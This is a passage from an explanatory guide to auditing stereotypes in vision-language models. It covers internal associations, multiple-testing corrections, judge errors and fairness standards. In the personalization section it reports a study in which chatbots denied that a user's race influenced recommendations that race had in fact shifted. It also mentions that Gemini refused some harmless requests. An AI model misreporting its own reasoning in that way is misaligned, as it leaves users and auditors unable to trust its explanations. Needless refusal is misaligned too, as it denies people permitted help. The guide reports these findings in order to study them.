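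For firefighters and construction workers, the score was on the male side from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it was on the female side in the middle layers, then fell sharply, in several cases crossing to the male side, before the model answered "male". The researchers found no occupation with the opposite pattern.

Safety training did not create this pattern, since the version of Qwen2-VL from before that stage already shows a milder form of it. Safety training may have strengthened the late drop, but the main cause must precede it. The researchers have not established why the default is male.

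To test whether the association in the middle layers affects the answer, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed it. They subtracted the average of the male words from the average of the female words, which gives a direction $d$ of length 1. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL they deleted the part of each image token $h$ that points along $d$:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

If $d$ were (1, 0) and $h$ were (3, 2), $h'$ would be (0, 2). After this change, the model called nurses female in 30% of pictures instead of 65%, and preschool teachers in 40% instead of 60%. Adding a female direction raised the share of female answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations that the model usually called male. Adding a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. These tests used only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation, but they show that the internal association can influence the answer.

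### Stereotypes in the reasoning text

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain a stereotype even when the final answer does not. In the study of ambiguous figures, Qwen2-VL listed its visual cues for a florist, wrote that people typically associate flower shops with women but that the job is not specific to either gender, and then guessed that the florist was male.

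*BBQ-V* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) scores this text as well as the answer. Each of its 14,144 items pairs an ambiguous BBQ question with a real photo of several people with blurred faces. The correct answer is still that nobody can tell. A model judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the outcome disadvantages a group, whether the reasoning relies on generalisations about a group and whether the model recognises that evidence is missing.

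When shown a photo of a Jewish leader and the Pope, the model SophiaVL-R1 reasoned that the Pope was "not typically associated with greedy behavior" and so answered that the other man was a "greedy scammer". Multiple-choice questions can hide such reasoning, because a model may pick "cannot be determined" for no good reason. InternVL3 scored 58% with open answers and 73% with multiple choice.

In another test, all four models did worse when they were given the photo. Gemma 3 12B scored 80% with the text alone and 63% with the photo. The researchers explain that the models usually declined to answer without an image. Neutral replies to written questions are therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to a photo.

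Narnaware and colleagues also claim that "thinking" models, which produce long reasoning before they answer, show more bias. Their results only weakly support this. The three thinking models scored 53.6%, 65.5% and 69.5%, an average of 62.9%, while the other 16 models averaged 63.7%. The models also come from different developers, so the differences in their scores may not be due to the reasoning.

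Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off is a better test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for text. The model labels each word in a list of words about work and home, for example, with one of two names, such as Ben and Julia. The score is the share of work words labelled "Ben" plus the share of home words labelled "Julia", minus 1. If the shares are 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.7, and an even mixture scores 0. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not all. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction in ten text models.

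In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of the reasoning instead of its content. They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words more slowly when the categories conflict with a stereotype. They instructed a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family" in one condition, and to do the reverse in the other. The correct answer is clear in both, so any difference must come from the reasoning.

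Four of the five models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used more tokens for the reversed pairing in most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more for the stereotyped pairing when the test concerned race or gender. Lee and Lai suggest that its safety mechanisms flagged that pairing. If so, extra tokens can reflect caution as well as an unfamiliar association, and the token count alone isn't enough to tell which. The tests also used only words, so they don't show whether a photo of a man or a woman would have the same effect.

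### What an internal association proves

A model needs to represent gender to describe a photo correctly, and it needs to encode the fact that most nurses are women to answer a question about the workforce. Finding this information inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model stereotypes people. It is harder to determine whether the information will affect the outputs users receive.

Some evidence suggests that a model can still encode stereotypes it no longer expresses. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three text models further training to reduce gender bias. Afterwards, the models continued sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" with less bias. But the internal associations remained, and a different kind of prompt could bring the stereotypes back. The improvement on structured tests did not always carry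 over to stories. Jia and colleagues found that models with stronger word associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

However, the stereotypes inside a model match those in its output more closely in some models than in others. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the two for stereotypes about women in three older text models and found a clear match in LLaMA-2-Chat but a weaker one in BERT.

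Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the layers that matter. They asked models whether a photo showed, say, a female nurse, then asked again with the wrong gender. During the second question they replaced the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers it computes, with a blend. If $A_0$ stands for the activations from the first question and $A_1$ for those from the second, the blend is

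$$A=0.4\,A_0+0.6\,A_1$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the activations of the last language layer shifted the answer about 65% as much as changing the gender word did, and replacing those of the first language layer shifted it 33% as much. Only part of these shifts can be bias, because a model should change its answer when the question names the wrong gender.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that almost none of the effect passes through a layer when nothing is replaced. They conclude that a model can represent gender without using it. This conclusion needs confirmation, because their main results tables list larger values for the same quantity. Another reason for caution is that when they weakened six layers in turn, a layer's sensitivity to replacement only weakly predicted the change in the bias score (a correlation of 0.33). Weakening the second most sensitive layer had almost no effect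 on the score.

An internal association is therefore a reason to try other prompts on a model whose answers look fair, but it doesn't establish that the answers are unfair. However, some image-search and ranking tools use the internal numbers directly, so the association can affect their results without any text. In a preliminary test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 70% to 80% of the pictures closest to the ambiguous florists and preschool teachers showed women. The women in that small collection mostly appeared indoors and the men outdoors, so the match may reflect the setting.

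### Refusals and neutral profiles in the audit

The team in the hypothetical audit first sorts the 10,000 outputs into refusals, bland profiles and full profiles, and compares the three rates across the ten groups. It keeps all 1,000 scenes in the count, because dropping every scene with a refusal would remove the pictures that the assistant handles worst. For each candidate pattern, it calculates how much the refusals could change the gap.

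The team then adds a test with prompts unrelated to the person in the photo, using 100 scenes from the half it has already searched. The user presents the edited photo as a picture of themselves and asks about compound interest. Everyone in the photos is an adult, so there would be no obvious justification for giving the seventy-year-olds a simpler explanation. The team avoids questions about bicycles, because a photo of someone mending one is evidence of what they know. It also asks for a translation of a fixed paragraph, which should be the same for everyone.

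If the assistant runs on an open model, the team can also examine its internal associations. Suppose the middle layers link the older man with words for frailty, although his profiles never mention it. The team would then try requests where frailty might matter, such as asking the assistant to suggest a weekend activity for him, and would report a stereotype only if one appeared in the answers.

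## Testing whether a difference is real

A search through thousands of words will turn up differences between groups even if the assistant ignores who is in the photo. Some arise by chance, because the assistant samples its words at random. Others come from the test itself, such as from the wording of the prompt or mistakes by a model judge. An auditor has to rule out both before attributing a difference to the perceived group.

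### Correcting for many tests

The usual measure of chance is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model treated the groups alike. By convention, researchers accept a difference when this probability is below 5%. The rule works for a single comparison chosen in advance. But suppose the 10,000 profiles contain 5,000 different words. Comparing each of the ten groups with the other nine gives 50,000 comparisons, and about 2,500 of them would pass at 5% by chance. (The real number would be somewhat lower, because very rare words can't reach 5%.)

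The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of one in a million. The probability of even one false finding in the whole search is then at most 5%. For "jazz", with 20 of its 50 uses in the younger Black man's profiles instead of the expected five, the probability of 20 or more by chance is

$$P(X\ge 20)=\sum_{k=20}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 2\times 10^{-8}$$

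"Jazz" passes easily, with a probability of about 2 in 100 million. "Luthier" appears once, and the chance that this one use falls in this man's profiles is 10%, so it fails even the ordinary 5% test.

"Kind" has a $z$ of 3.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0002. That would be convincing for a single test, but it is 200 times the Bonferroni threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

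$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings, where $q$ is the acceptable share of false ones. With 50,000 comparisons and a $q$ of 5%, "kind" passes if at least 200 comparisons have p-values as small as its own. Chance would produce about ten such values, and ten is 5% of 200. If only 30 comparisons had p-values that small, about a third of them would probably be false, and "kind" would normally fail.

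Some studies report both kinds of correction. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), on bias in language models, uses Benjamini–Hochberg for its main results and adds Holm–Bonferroni, a refinement of Bonferroni, which left fewer findings significant. Correction removes few findings when the effects are strong. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of models that score images, 22 of 36 results were significant before a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 20 after it.

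It also matters which comparisons the correction covers. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects for the many words within each comparison, but not for its nine subject areas or its several models and metrics, so it treats patterns across areas as descriptive only. The hypothetical audit also searches for phrases of up to three words, so it would make well over 50,000 comparisons in total.

### How many answers a test needs

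A real difference can fail a test because there are too few answers. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates in two groups, the number of answers needed from each is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the threshold and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of $z_\beta$ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and is 0.84 for 80%. With these values, telling a rate of 10% from one of 13% takes about 1,770 answers per group. At the threshold of one in a million, $z_\alpha$ rises to 4.89 and the test needs about 7,400 answers per group. With 1,000 profiles per group, the audit would detect this difference only a little over half the time, even at the uncorrected 5% threshold.

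Matched scenes can reduce the number of answers an audit needs. Models tend to use words for kindness in some scenes no matter who is shown, and comparing both groups in the same scene removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two groups shown in the same scenes. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.2, the audit needs about 20% fewer answers.

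### Testing candidates on fresh outputs

A strict correction favours differences that are easy to detect, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. Suppose a demeaning word appears in three profiles, all of the same group. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000, which is still far too high to pass the corrected test. A small shift in common words, such as "kind", can also fail, although it affects many more people.

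The solution is to search for patterns in one set of outputs and test them on another, which is why the team set aside 500 scenes. The team uses the first set only to find candidate patterns, so it can choose them by any method, including its own judgement of which would matter. The choice can't bias the test, because nobody has yet seen the profiles in the second set.

Suppose the team chooses four candidates, including "jazz" and words for kindness. The Bonferroni threshold is now 0.05/4, or 0.0125. In the held-out scenes, words for kindness appear in 90 of the older white man's 500 profiles and 60 of the younger white man's. If the two profiles of each scene vary independently, about 79 scenes have such words only for the older man and 49 only for the younger. McNemar's test compares just these two numbers:

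$$z=\frac{79-49}{\sqrt{79+49}}\approx 2.65$$

The p-value is about 0.01, so the difference passes, although "kind" failed the Bonferroni test, which used twice as many scenes but corrected for 50,000 comparisons. The team was somewhat lucky, because a real difference of this size would pass in the held-out half only a little over 50% of the time. They would need about 800 new scenes to raise that to 80%.

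*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measures both the benefit and the drawback of using a second sample when searching for kinds of question on which a language model makes more mistakes. In simulations with no real patterns, a Benjamini–Hochberg search with $q$ at 10% found at least one false pattern in 5% to 7% of runs. Checking the findings on held-out examples reduced this to less than 2%. But with only 55 to 80 examples in each half, the paper's own two-stage procedure confirmed a real difference of ten percentage points in less than 4% of simulations.

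A result of "no difference" therefore means little without an estimate of what the test could have detected. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applications, loans and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. To check the test, they planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero, so the test could have missed small differences in triage. The team in the hypothetical audit could do a similar check by adding a phrase about kindness to 6% of one group's profiles and seeing whether its methods find it.

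### Scores that chance pushes above zero

Many bias scores measure the size of a difference and ignore its direction, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. One example is the normalised total variation score, which runs from 0 to 100. The table shows what an unbiased model would score on average, depending on how often an attribute such as "engineer" appears across all the answers.

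| Appearances | Two groups | Seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 37 |
| 100 | 8 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in every common summary of differences between groups that they examined. For the variance between groups, they give the exact size of the error. If $Y_k$ is the measured rate for group $k$, $\mu_k$ the true rate and $\sigma_k$ the standard error, then on average

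$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. Lum and colleagues applied a version of this correction to a classifier that predicts whether people earn over $50,000. The classifier's success at identifying high earners seemed to differ by race and by age, but after the correction the researchers could no longer rule out that it was the same across groups. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test data.

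A shuffled-label baseline works for almost any score, including MaxToxicity. The auditor keeps all the answers, reassigns the group labels at random and recalculates the score, perhaps 1,000 times. The average of the shuffled scores is the score to expect by chance, and the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data gives a p-value. If the images are matched, the auditor should shuffle labels only among versions of the same scene. If the audit's score for hobbies were 30 and the shuffled scores averaged 24, most of the 30 would be due to chance. With $N$ shuffles, the p-value can't be below $1/(N+1)$, so 1,000 shuffles are far too few for a threshold of one in a million.

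Some researchers already use this baseline. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, subtract a shuffled score when they measure whether a model's mistakes cluster in certain regions, because otherwise a model that is wrong almost everywhere would seem geographically biased. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, measured how closely CLIP-style models associate phrases about work with male or female faces. One model's average association was 0.42, but shuffled labels gave 0.21, so about half of the apparent bias would appear even without any real link to gender. The study's other figures may be unreliable, because several printed confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates.

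Published scores are harder to interpret without a baseline, so an auditor should first check how a study treats rare attributes. Howard and colleagues set a minimum count, and Le Jeune and colleagues used significance tests. Hirota and colleagues averaged the scores of all the jobs, subjects and traits in their stories, and described neither a minimum count nor a chance baseline. GPT-5's gender score of 14.5 is what an unbiased model would average if each attribute appeared about 30 times. InternVL3.5-14B's score of 71.7 for jobs could be due to chance only if a large share of the jobs appeared just once. A model that writes more varied stories will tend to score worse, because more of its attributes are rare.

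The explanation task has a different chance level. If the researchers had scored each term separately, with about 100 comparisons per term, an unbiased model would average about 8. Many of the published gender scores are much lower, so the researchers probably combined the 20 terms in each subject, which would put the chance level at about 2. InternVL3-14B's score of 14.4 is far above that, but five of the 20 models scored between 2.3 and 2.9, and those scores are weak evidence of bias.

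### Repeated answers to the same image

An auditor can easily collect more answers by asking about each photo several times, but these answers resemble each other and add less information than answers about new photos. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for the loss. If there are $m$ answers per image and their correlation is $\rho$, the total number of answers must be divided by

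$$1+\rho(m-1)$$

If a model gives ten answers about each of 100 photos, and answers about the same photo have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 5.5. The 1,000 answers are therefore equivalent to about 180 independent ones.

Treating related results as independent makes findings look far more certain than they are. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the margin of error on a reading test. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that treating five repeated runs as independent produced false positives in 22% to 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%.

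Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each question first and then calculate the margin of error from those averages. The hypothetical audit mostly avoids the problem because it has one profile per image and compares groups within scenes. By contrast, Lee, Jeon and colleagues' experiment had 50 stories about each photo but only ten people per group. Miller also advises against making the model's sampling less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

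### Rewording the prompt

A difference that appears with only one wording of a question may be an accident of that wording. GRAS, a benchmark for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, therefore asks each question in five ways, such as "Is the person in the image polite?" and "Does the person look polite?" In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) used it to ask five small open models about 100 personality traits for each of 5,010 photos, a total of 2.5 million questions per model.

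The GRAS score is the number of traits, out of 100, for which a model's probability of answering "yes" differs significantly between groups, averaged over the four attributes. The models scored from 98 to 100. However, a trait counts if any one of the five wordings gives a p-value of 5% or less, with no correction. An unbiased model would therefore not score 0. It would average 5 if the five wordings always gave the same result, and about 23 if their results were independent, since

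$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

Scores of 98 and above are far beyond that, so the differences are statistically significant. But with so many photos, even slight differences can be significant, and the score doesn't measure their size. The photos also aren't matched, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that facial expressions may have affected the answers.

Malik and colleagues also found that rewording a question significantly changed the probability of a "yes", and concluded that bias tests need several wordings. The advice is sound, but this result alone doesn't establish it, because a wording that makes a model answer "yes" more often for everyone can leave the gap between groups unchanged.

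Other evidence suggests that rewording a prompt more often changes the size of a difference than its direction. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tried two rewordings in each of three tasks and found broadly consistent results, with a few large exceptions. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested ten wordings on preferences unrelated to social groups. When an object and text in an image conflicted, the model favored the object under every wording, following it between 69% and 99% of the time. A bigger change to the task can reverse the direction, as happened with GPT-5's preference on education between a forced choice and individual ratings.

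An apparent effect of wording can be an artefact. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, new wordings seemed to turn a slight advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage of 0.32 points. But the groups had received different applications in that part of the test, and comparing the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure that the effect of order was larger.

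The audit team repeats its four tests on the same scenes with five rewordings of the profile request. It reports the range of results and accepts a pattern only if its direction stays the same across the rewordings. Accepting any pattern that passes at the 5% level with just one rewording would bring back the weakness of the GRAS score.

### Errors of the model judge

If a model judge labels the profiles, its mistakes can hide a difference or create one. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of the profiles that praise kindness, but also labels 5% of the others as praising it. True rates of 18% and 12% would then be measured as about 20.3% and 15.2%, so the gap would shrink from 6 points to about 5. Now suppose both true rates are 12% and the judge still correctly labels 90% of the profiles that praise kindness, but wrongly labels 10% of the older man's other profiles and 5% of the younger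 man's. The measured rates would be 19.6% and 15.2%, a gap of more than 4 points caused entirely by the judge's errors. High overall agreement with human readers doesn't rule this out, so the auditor needs to check the judge's errors separately for each group.

A model judge can be less reliable when it is told which group each answer was for. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with different names, using a model judge to compare pairs of answers. When the researchers told the judge which group each answer was for, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups and asked the judge which answer would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders.

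Even a perfect judge would find stereotypes by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. The study therefore subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

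The team removes words that reveal age, race or gender before the judge reads the profiles. Two people also label 100 profiles from each group without knowing which group each profile belongs to, and the team uses their labels to compare the judge's errors across groups.

### Testing again after an update

A result applies to one version of a model. In Hirota and colleagues' story task, GPT-5 had a lower gender score than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (21.6 against 14.3). These changes may partly reflect how varied the stories were, but the results give no reason to assume that a newer model is fairer. Hirota and colleagues recommend testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards.

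The team therefore keeps its images, prompts and definitions, and repeats the four tests after every update. It also runs a new search, because an update can introduce patterns that the old list doesn't include.

A change in a gap between model versions needs its own test. Suppose the gap in words for kindness falls from 6 points to 3 after an update, with 1,000 scenes each time. The new gap is just short of significant at the 5% level, but this doesn't show that the update removed the bias. Each gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the change between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A change of 3 points or more would occur about one time in six even if the update had made no difference.

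### Reading someone else's result

These questions help in judging a published finding:

- How many comparisons did the researchers make, including any they left out of the main results, and did the correction cover them all?
- Did they test the pattern on new outputs or on the ones where they found it?
- How often did the word or attribute appear? With fewer than about ten appearances, a large ratio or distance score means little.
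- What would the score be with shuffled labels?
- How many different people or scenes do the answers cover?
- Does the difference keep its direction when the prompt changes?
- Did the judge know the groups, and did anyone check its errors for each group?
- How large is the difference in percentage points, and what is its margin of error?
- If the study found no difference, what is the smallest one it could reliably have detected?
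- Which version of the model did the researchers test, and do people still use it?

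## Deciding whether a pattern is a stereotype and does harm

Suppose three differences between the older and the younger white man remain after the tests in the hypothetical audit. The older man's profiles contain more words for kindness, describe him as retired more often and mention the light more often. All three are biases in the statistical sense, but they should be judged differently. No common belief connects older people with light. Assuming that people of seventy are retired is a fairly safe generalisation. The extra praise for kindness matches the belief that older people are warm but not very competent, and nothing in the photo supports it.

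Few real cases are this clear. An auditor has to decide what an unbiased result would look like, whether there is a good reason for the model to treat people differently, and whose opinion should settle doubtful cases. Even then, people disagree about what makes a stereotype harmful.

### Equal shares, real shares and expectations

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes two rival standards for who should appear in generated images. Demographic parity requires equal shares of each group, regardless of the real figures. Proportional representation requires shares that match an outside source, such as a census. A third possible standard is what users expect to see.

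Suppose a model draws 1,000 pictures of nurses, and 85% of them show women. Women make up 87% of nurses in the United States. Suppose also that a survey finds that users expect 95%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the same result gets three verdicts:

| Standard | Target | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +35 points | too many women |
| US workforce | 87% | −2 points | acceptable |
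| Users' expectations | 95% | −10 points | too few women |

Equal shares avoid repeating today's imbalances in new pictures, and an auditor can set them without statistics. But each share depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. With five racial groups, each gets 20% of the pictures. If the auditor splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, there are six groups, and those two together get a third.

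Images that match real shares give viewers an accurate idea of the world, and comparing a model's output with those shares shows when it exaggerates an imbalance. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. In another, about 10% of the pictures of engineers showed women, although women made up 25% of the training examples. But a model that matches real shares also reproduces any injustice behind them, and someone has to choose which country and year to use for the comparison.

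The reference figures should fit the prompt as well. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, where a model should lose no marks for drawing only men. The paper's measure compares generated pictures $G$ with a reference population $R$ on a whole set $\mathcal C$ of characteristics and takes the largest gap:

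$$\text{MPR}=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\left|\,\mathbb E_{G}[c(X)]-\mathbb E_{R}[c(X)]\,\right|$$

In the simplest case, $c(X)$ is 1 if picture $X$ shows a member of a given group and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose young women, young men, old women and old men each make up a quarter of the reference population, and a model draws only young women and old men, in equal numbers. Its shares of women and of old people both match the reference population, but it draws no old women, so the score is 0.25.

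The argument for comparing pictures with users' expectations is that the pictures are for the users. Researchers can measure these expectations directly. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants described what they imagined for a prompt before they saw any pictures, and learned only at the end that the pictures were AI-generated. But expectations may also be stereotypes. The users in the nurse example overestimate the share of nurses who are women, so a model that met their expectations would confirm their mistake.

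*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets users set a target for how groups are represented. A language model then rewrites the prompt into a version for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". Most people will probably never change this setting, so the developer's default still matters.

Whichever standard an auditor chooses, they also need to set a tolerance for how far a model can be from it and still pass. Smith and colleagues found that many studies name an ideal and measure the distance from it, but never set an acceptable limit. The tolerance should also allow for chance. With 1,000 pictures, the nurse model's true share of women is probably between 83% and 87%, which is within five points of the workforce figure. With 100 pictures, the range would be 78% to 92%, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the model passed.

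Real-world shares are a weaker defence for a profile, because a profile describes one person. Even if people of seventy volunteer more on average, that doesn't establish that this man volunteers. A group average is some evidence about each member, but the profile presents the guess as a fact, and the assistant could write about the bicycle without guessing. The matched photos contain the same evidence about everyone's character, so the team's standard is that profiles should mention character traits at equal rates across groups.

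### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini made the opposite of the usual error by depicting America's Founding Fathers and the Pope as people of colour, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. A request for a German soldier in 1943 produced what appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had offended users and shown bias, according to Michigan Public (2024).

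Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world might want variety in a picture of football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to account for prompts where showing a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

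Variety was a reasonable standard for the dog walker, but it was a mistake to apply it to prompts that already determined who should appear. An auditor who scored Gemini's pictures only on variety would have rated the soldiers a success.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured how often adding a diversity instruction to prompts about historical events makes the pictures less accurate. In the tests on race, the pictures became more diverse in 54.7% of cases, and 63.8% of those cases (about 35% of the total) also became less accurate. Supplying the model with historical facts avoided this loss and made its pictures more accurate than they had been without any instruction. Before scoring pictures, an auditor should therefore separate prompts with a factual answer from open ones and use a different standard for each.

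### Adapting to the user

A model may also have a good reason to answer two people differently. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied when adapting to a user becomes stereotyping. They sent about 120,000 requests for advice on universities or neighbourhoods to seven chatbots. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others hinted at it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering with an organisation that serves Black communities. The rest gave no indication of race.

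To measure the effect, they looked up the real population of each recommended place. If $R$ is the list of recommendations and $g$ the user's racial group, the score is

$$\text{Mean share}(R,g)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\text{people of group } g \text{ in } r}{\text{all people in } r}$$

After each answer, the researchers asked the chatbot whether race had influenced it. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users. For example, recommendations of two neighbourhoods that are 10% and 30% Black would score 20%.

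| Model | No sign of race | Model denied using race | Model said it used race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

When a Black user had stated their race, the models' explanations usually cited it as a factor. Using it could be helpful, because someone who mentions their race in such a request may want the answer to reflect it. The results in the middle column are more troubling because race still shifted the recommendations, though by less, and the models' explanations denied its influence. An auditor therefore can't determine whether race affected a recommendation by asking the model.

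Hints from dialect alone had little or no effect on the places recommended, but changed the reasons the models gave. Although all the users had the same concerns about cost, the models emphasized part-time work more for Black users and lenient admissions more for Hispanic users.

Ignoring race completely can also disadvantage users who aren't white. When a request gave no sign of race, the recommendations were close to those for white users, so everyone else had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that fitted them equally well. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore want models to adapt to race when the user wants this, and to do so transparently.

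Adapting recommendations to a user's race can be crude even when it is welcome. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study, which reflects a narrow view of where Black people live. The neighbourhoods Gemini recommended were home to more than half.

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into a strict rule that a model should adapt to a user's age or gender only on request. They tested eight models that take spoken questions. In the stereotyping test, a model chose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped response to a speaker, and an even split counted as unbiased. Qwen3-Omni recognised 88% of elderly voices but chose the stereotyped response for them only 53% of the time. This rose to 85% when the prompt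 also stated the speaker's age in writing. Across the models, stating the age raised stereotyped choices by an average of 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9 for young ones.

For gender, the models that stereotyped less also tended to adapt less when users asked them to. This is only a tendency across eight models, and the test of adaptation used simple tasks, such as choosing between a men's and a women's razor. But it suggests that a developer who trains a model to ignore gender may also make it worse at requests where gender matters.

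Ambilduke and colleagues point out that other benchmarks conflict with the rule by rewarding a model for tailoring its answer to the speaker's gender or imitating their accent without being asked, so the same behaviour can raise one score and lower another. The rule also seems too strict for children, who may need a simpler answer without knowing to ask for it. The researchers tested adaptation to children, but they set no separate standard for elderly speakers because any such standard would rest on assumptions about older people's mental abilities.

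The same reasoning applies to the question about compound interest in the hypothetical audit. An assistant that simplifies its explanation because the user looks seventy is guessing from group membership, whereas one that simplifies because the user wrote that they have never understood percentages is responding to what they said. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) supports relying on what people say. It found that demographic profiles of users produced stereotyped answers instead of personal ones, and that real conversation history partly offset this.

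### Model judges

An auditor with thousands of candidate patterns may want to use a model judge to pick out the stereotypes. The judge that Howard and colleagues used was correct for 82% of the words it selected, but it found only 29% of the words that people considered stereotyped or offensive. The words it selects are therefore probably stereotypes, but those it passes over may well include many more.

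The judge may be least reliable on text from a similar model. Howard and colleagues also used a GPT model to filter GPT-4o's words, and warned that the filter may mainly detect stereotypes that GPT-4o already avoids.

Raj and colleagues report 73.68% agreement between GPT-4o and people on how biased 500 associations were. Agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it chance would produce. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

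$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If most associations were mild and both sides usually rated them that way, chance alone might produce 50% agreement, and 73.68% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47.

A judge's mistakes can also favour some groups. Le Jeune and colleagues had 23 models and 247 people rate the harmfulness of 1,580 associations from 1 to 5. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62. On average, the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did. They rated stereotypes about gender slightly more harmful.

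These gaps are small, but models from different companies shared them, so averaging several judges wouldn't remove them. The models also disagreed less than people did, which could make a shared mistake look like a reliable result. In the hypothetical audit, a model judge might underrate the pattern about older men for this reason.

### Human judges

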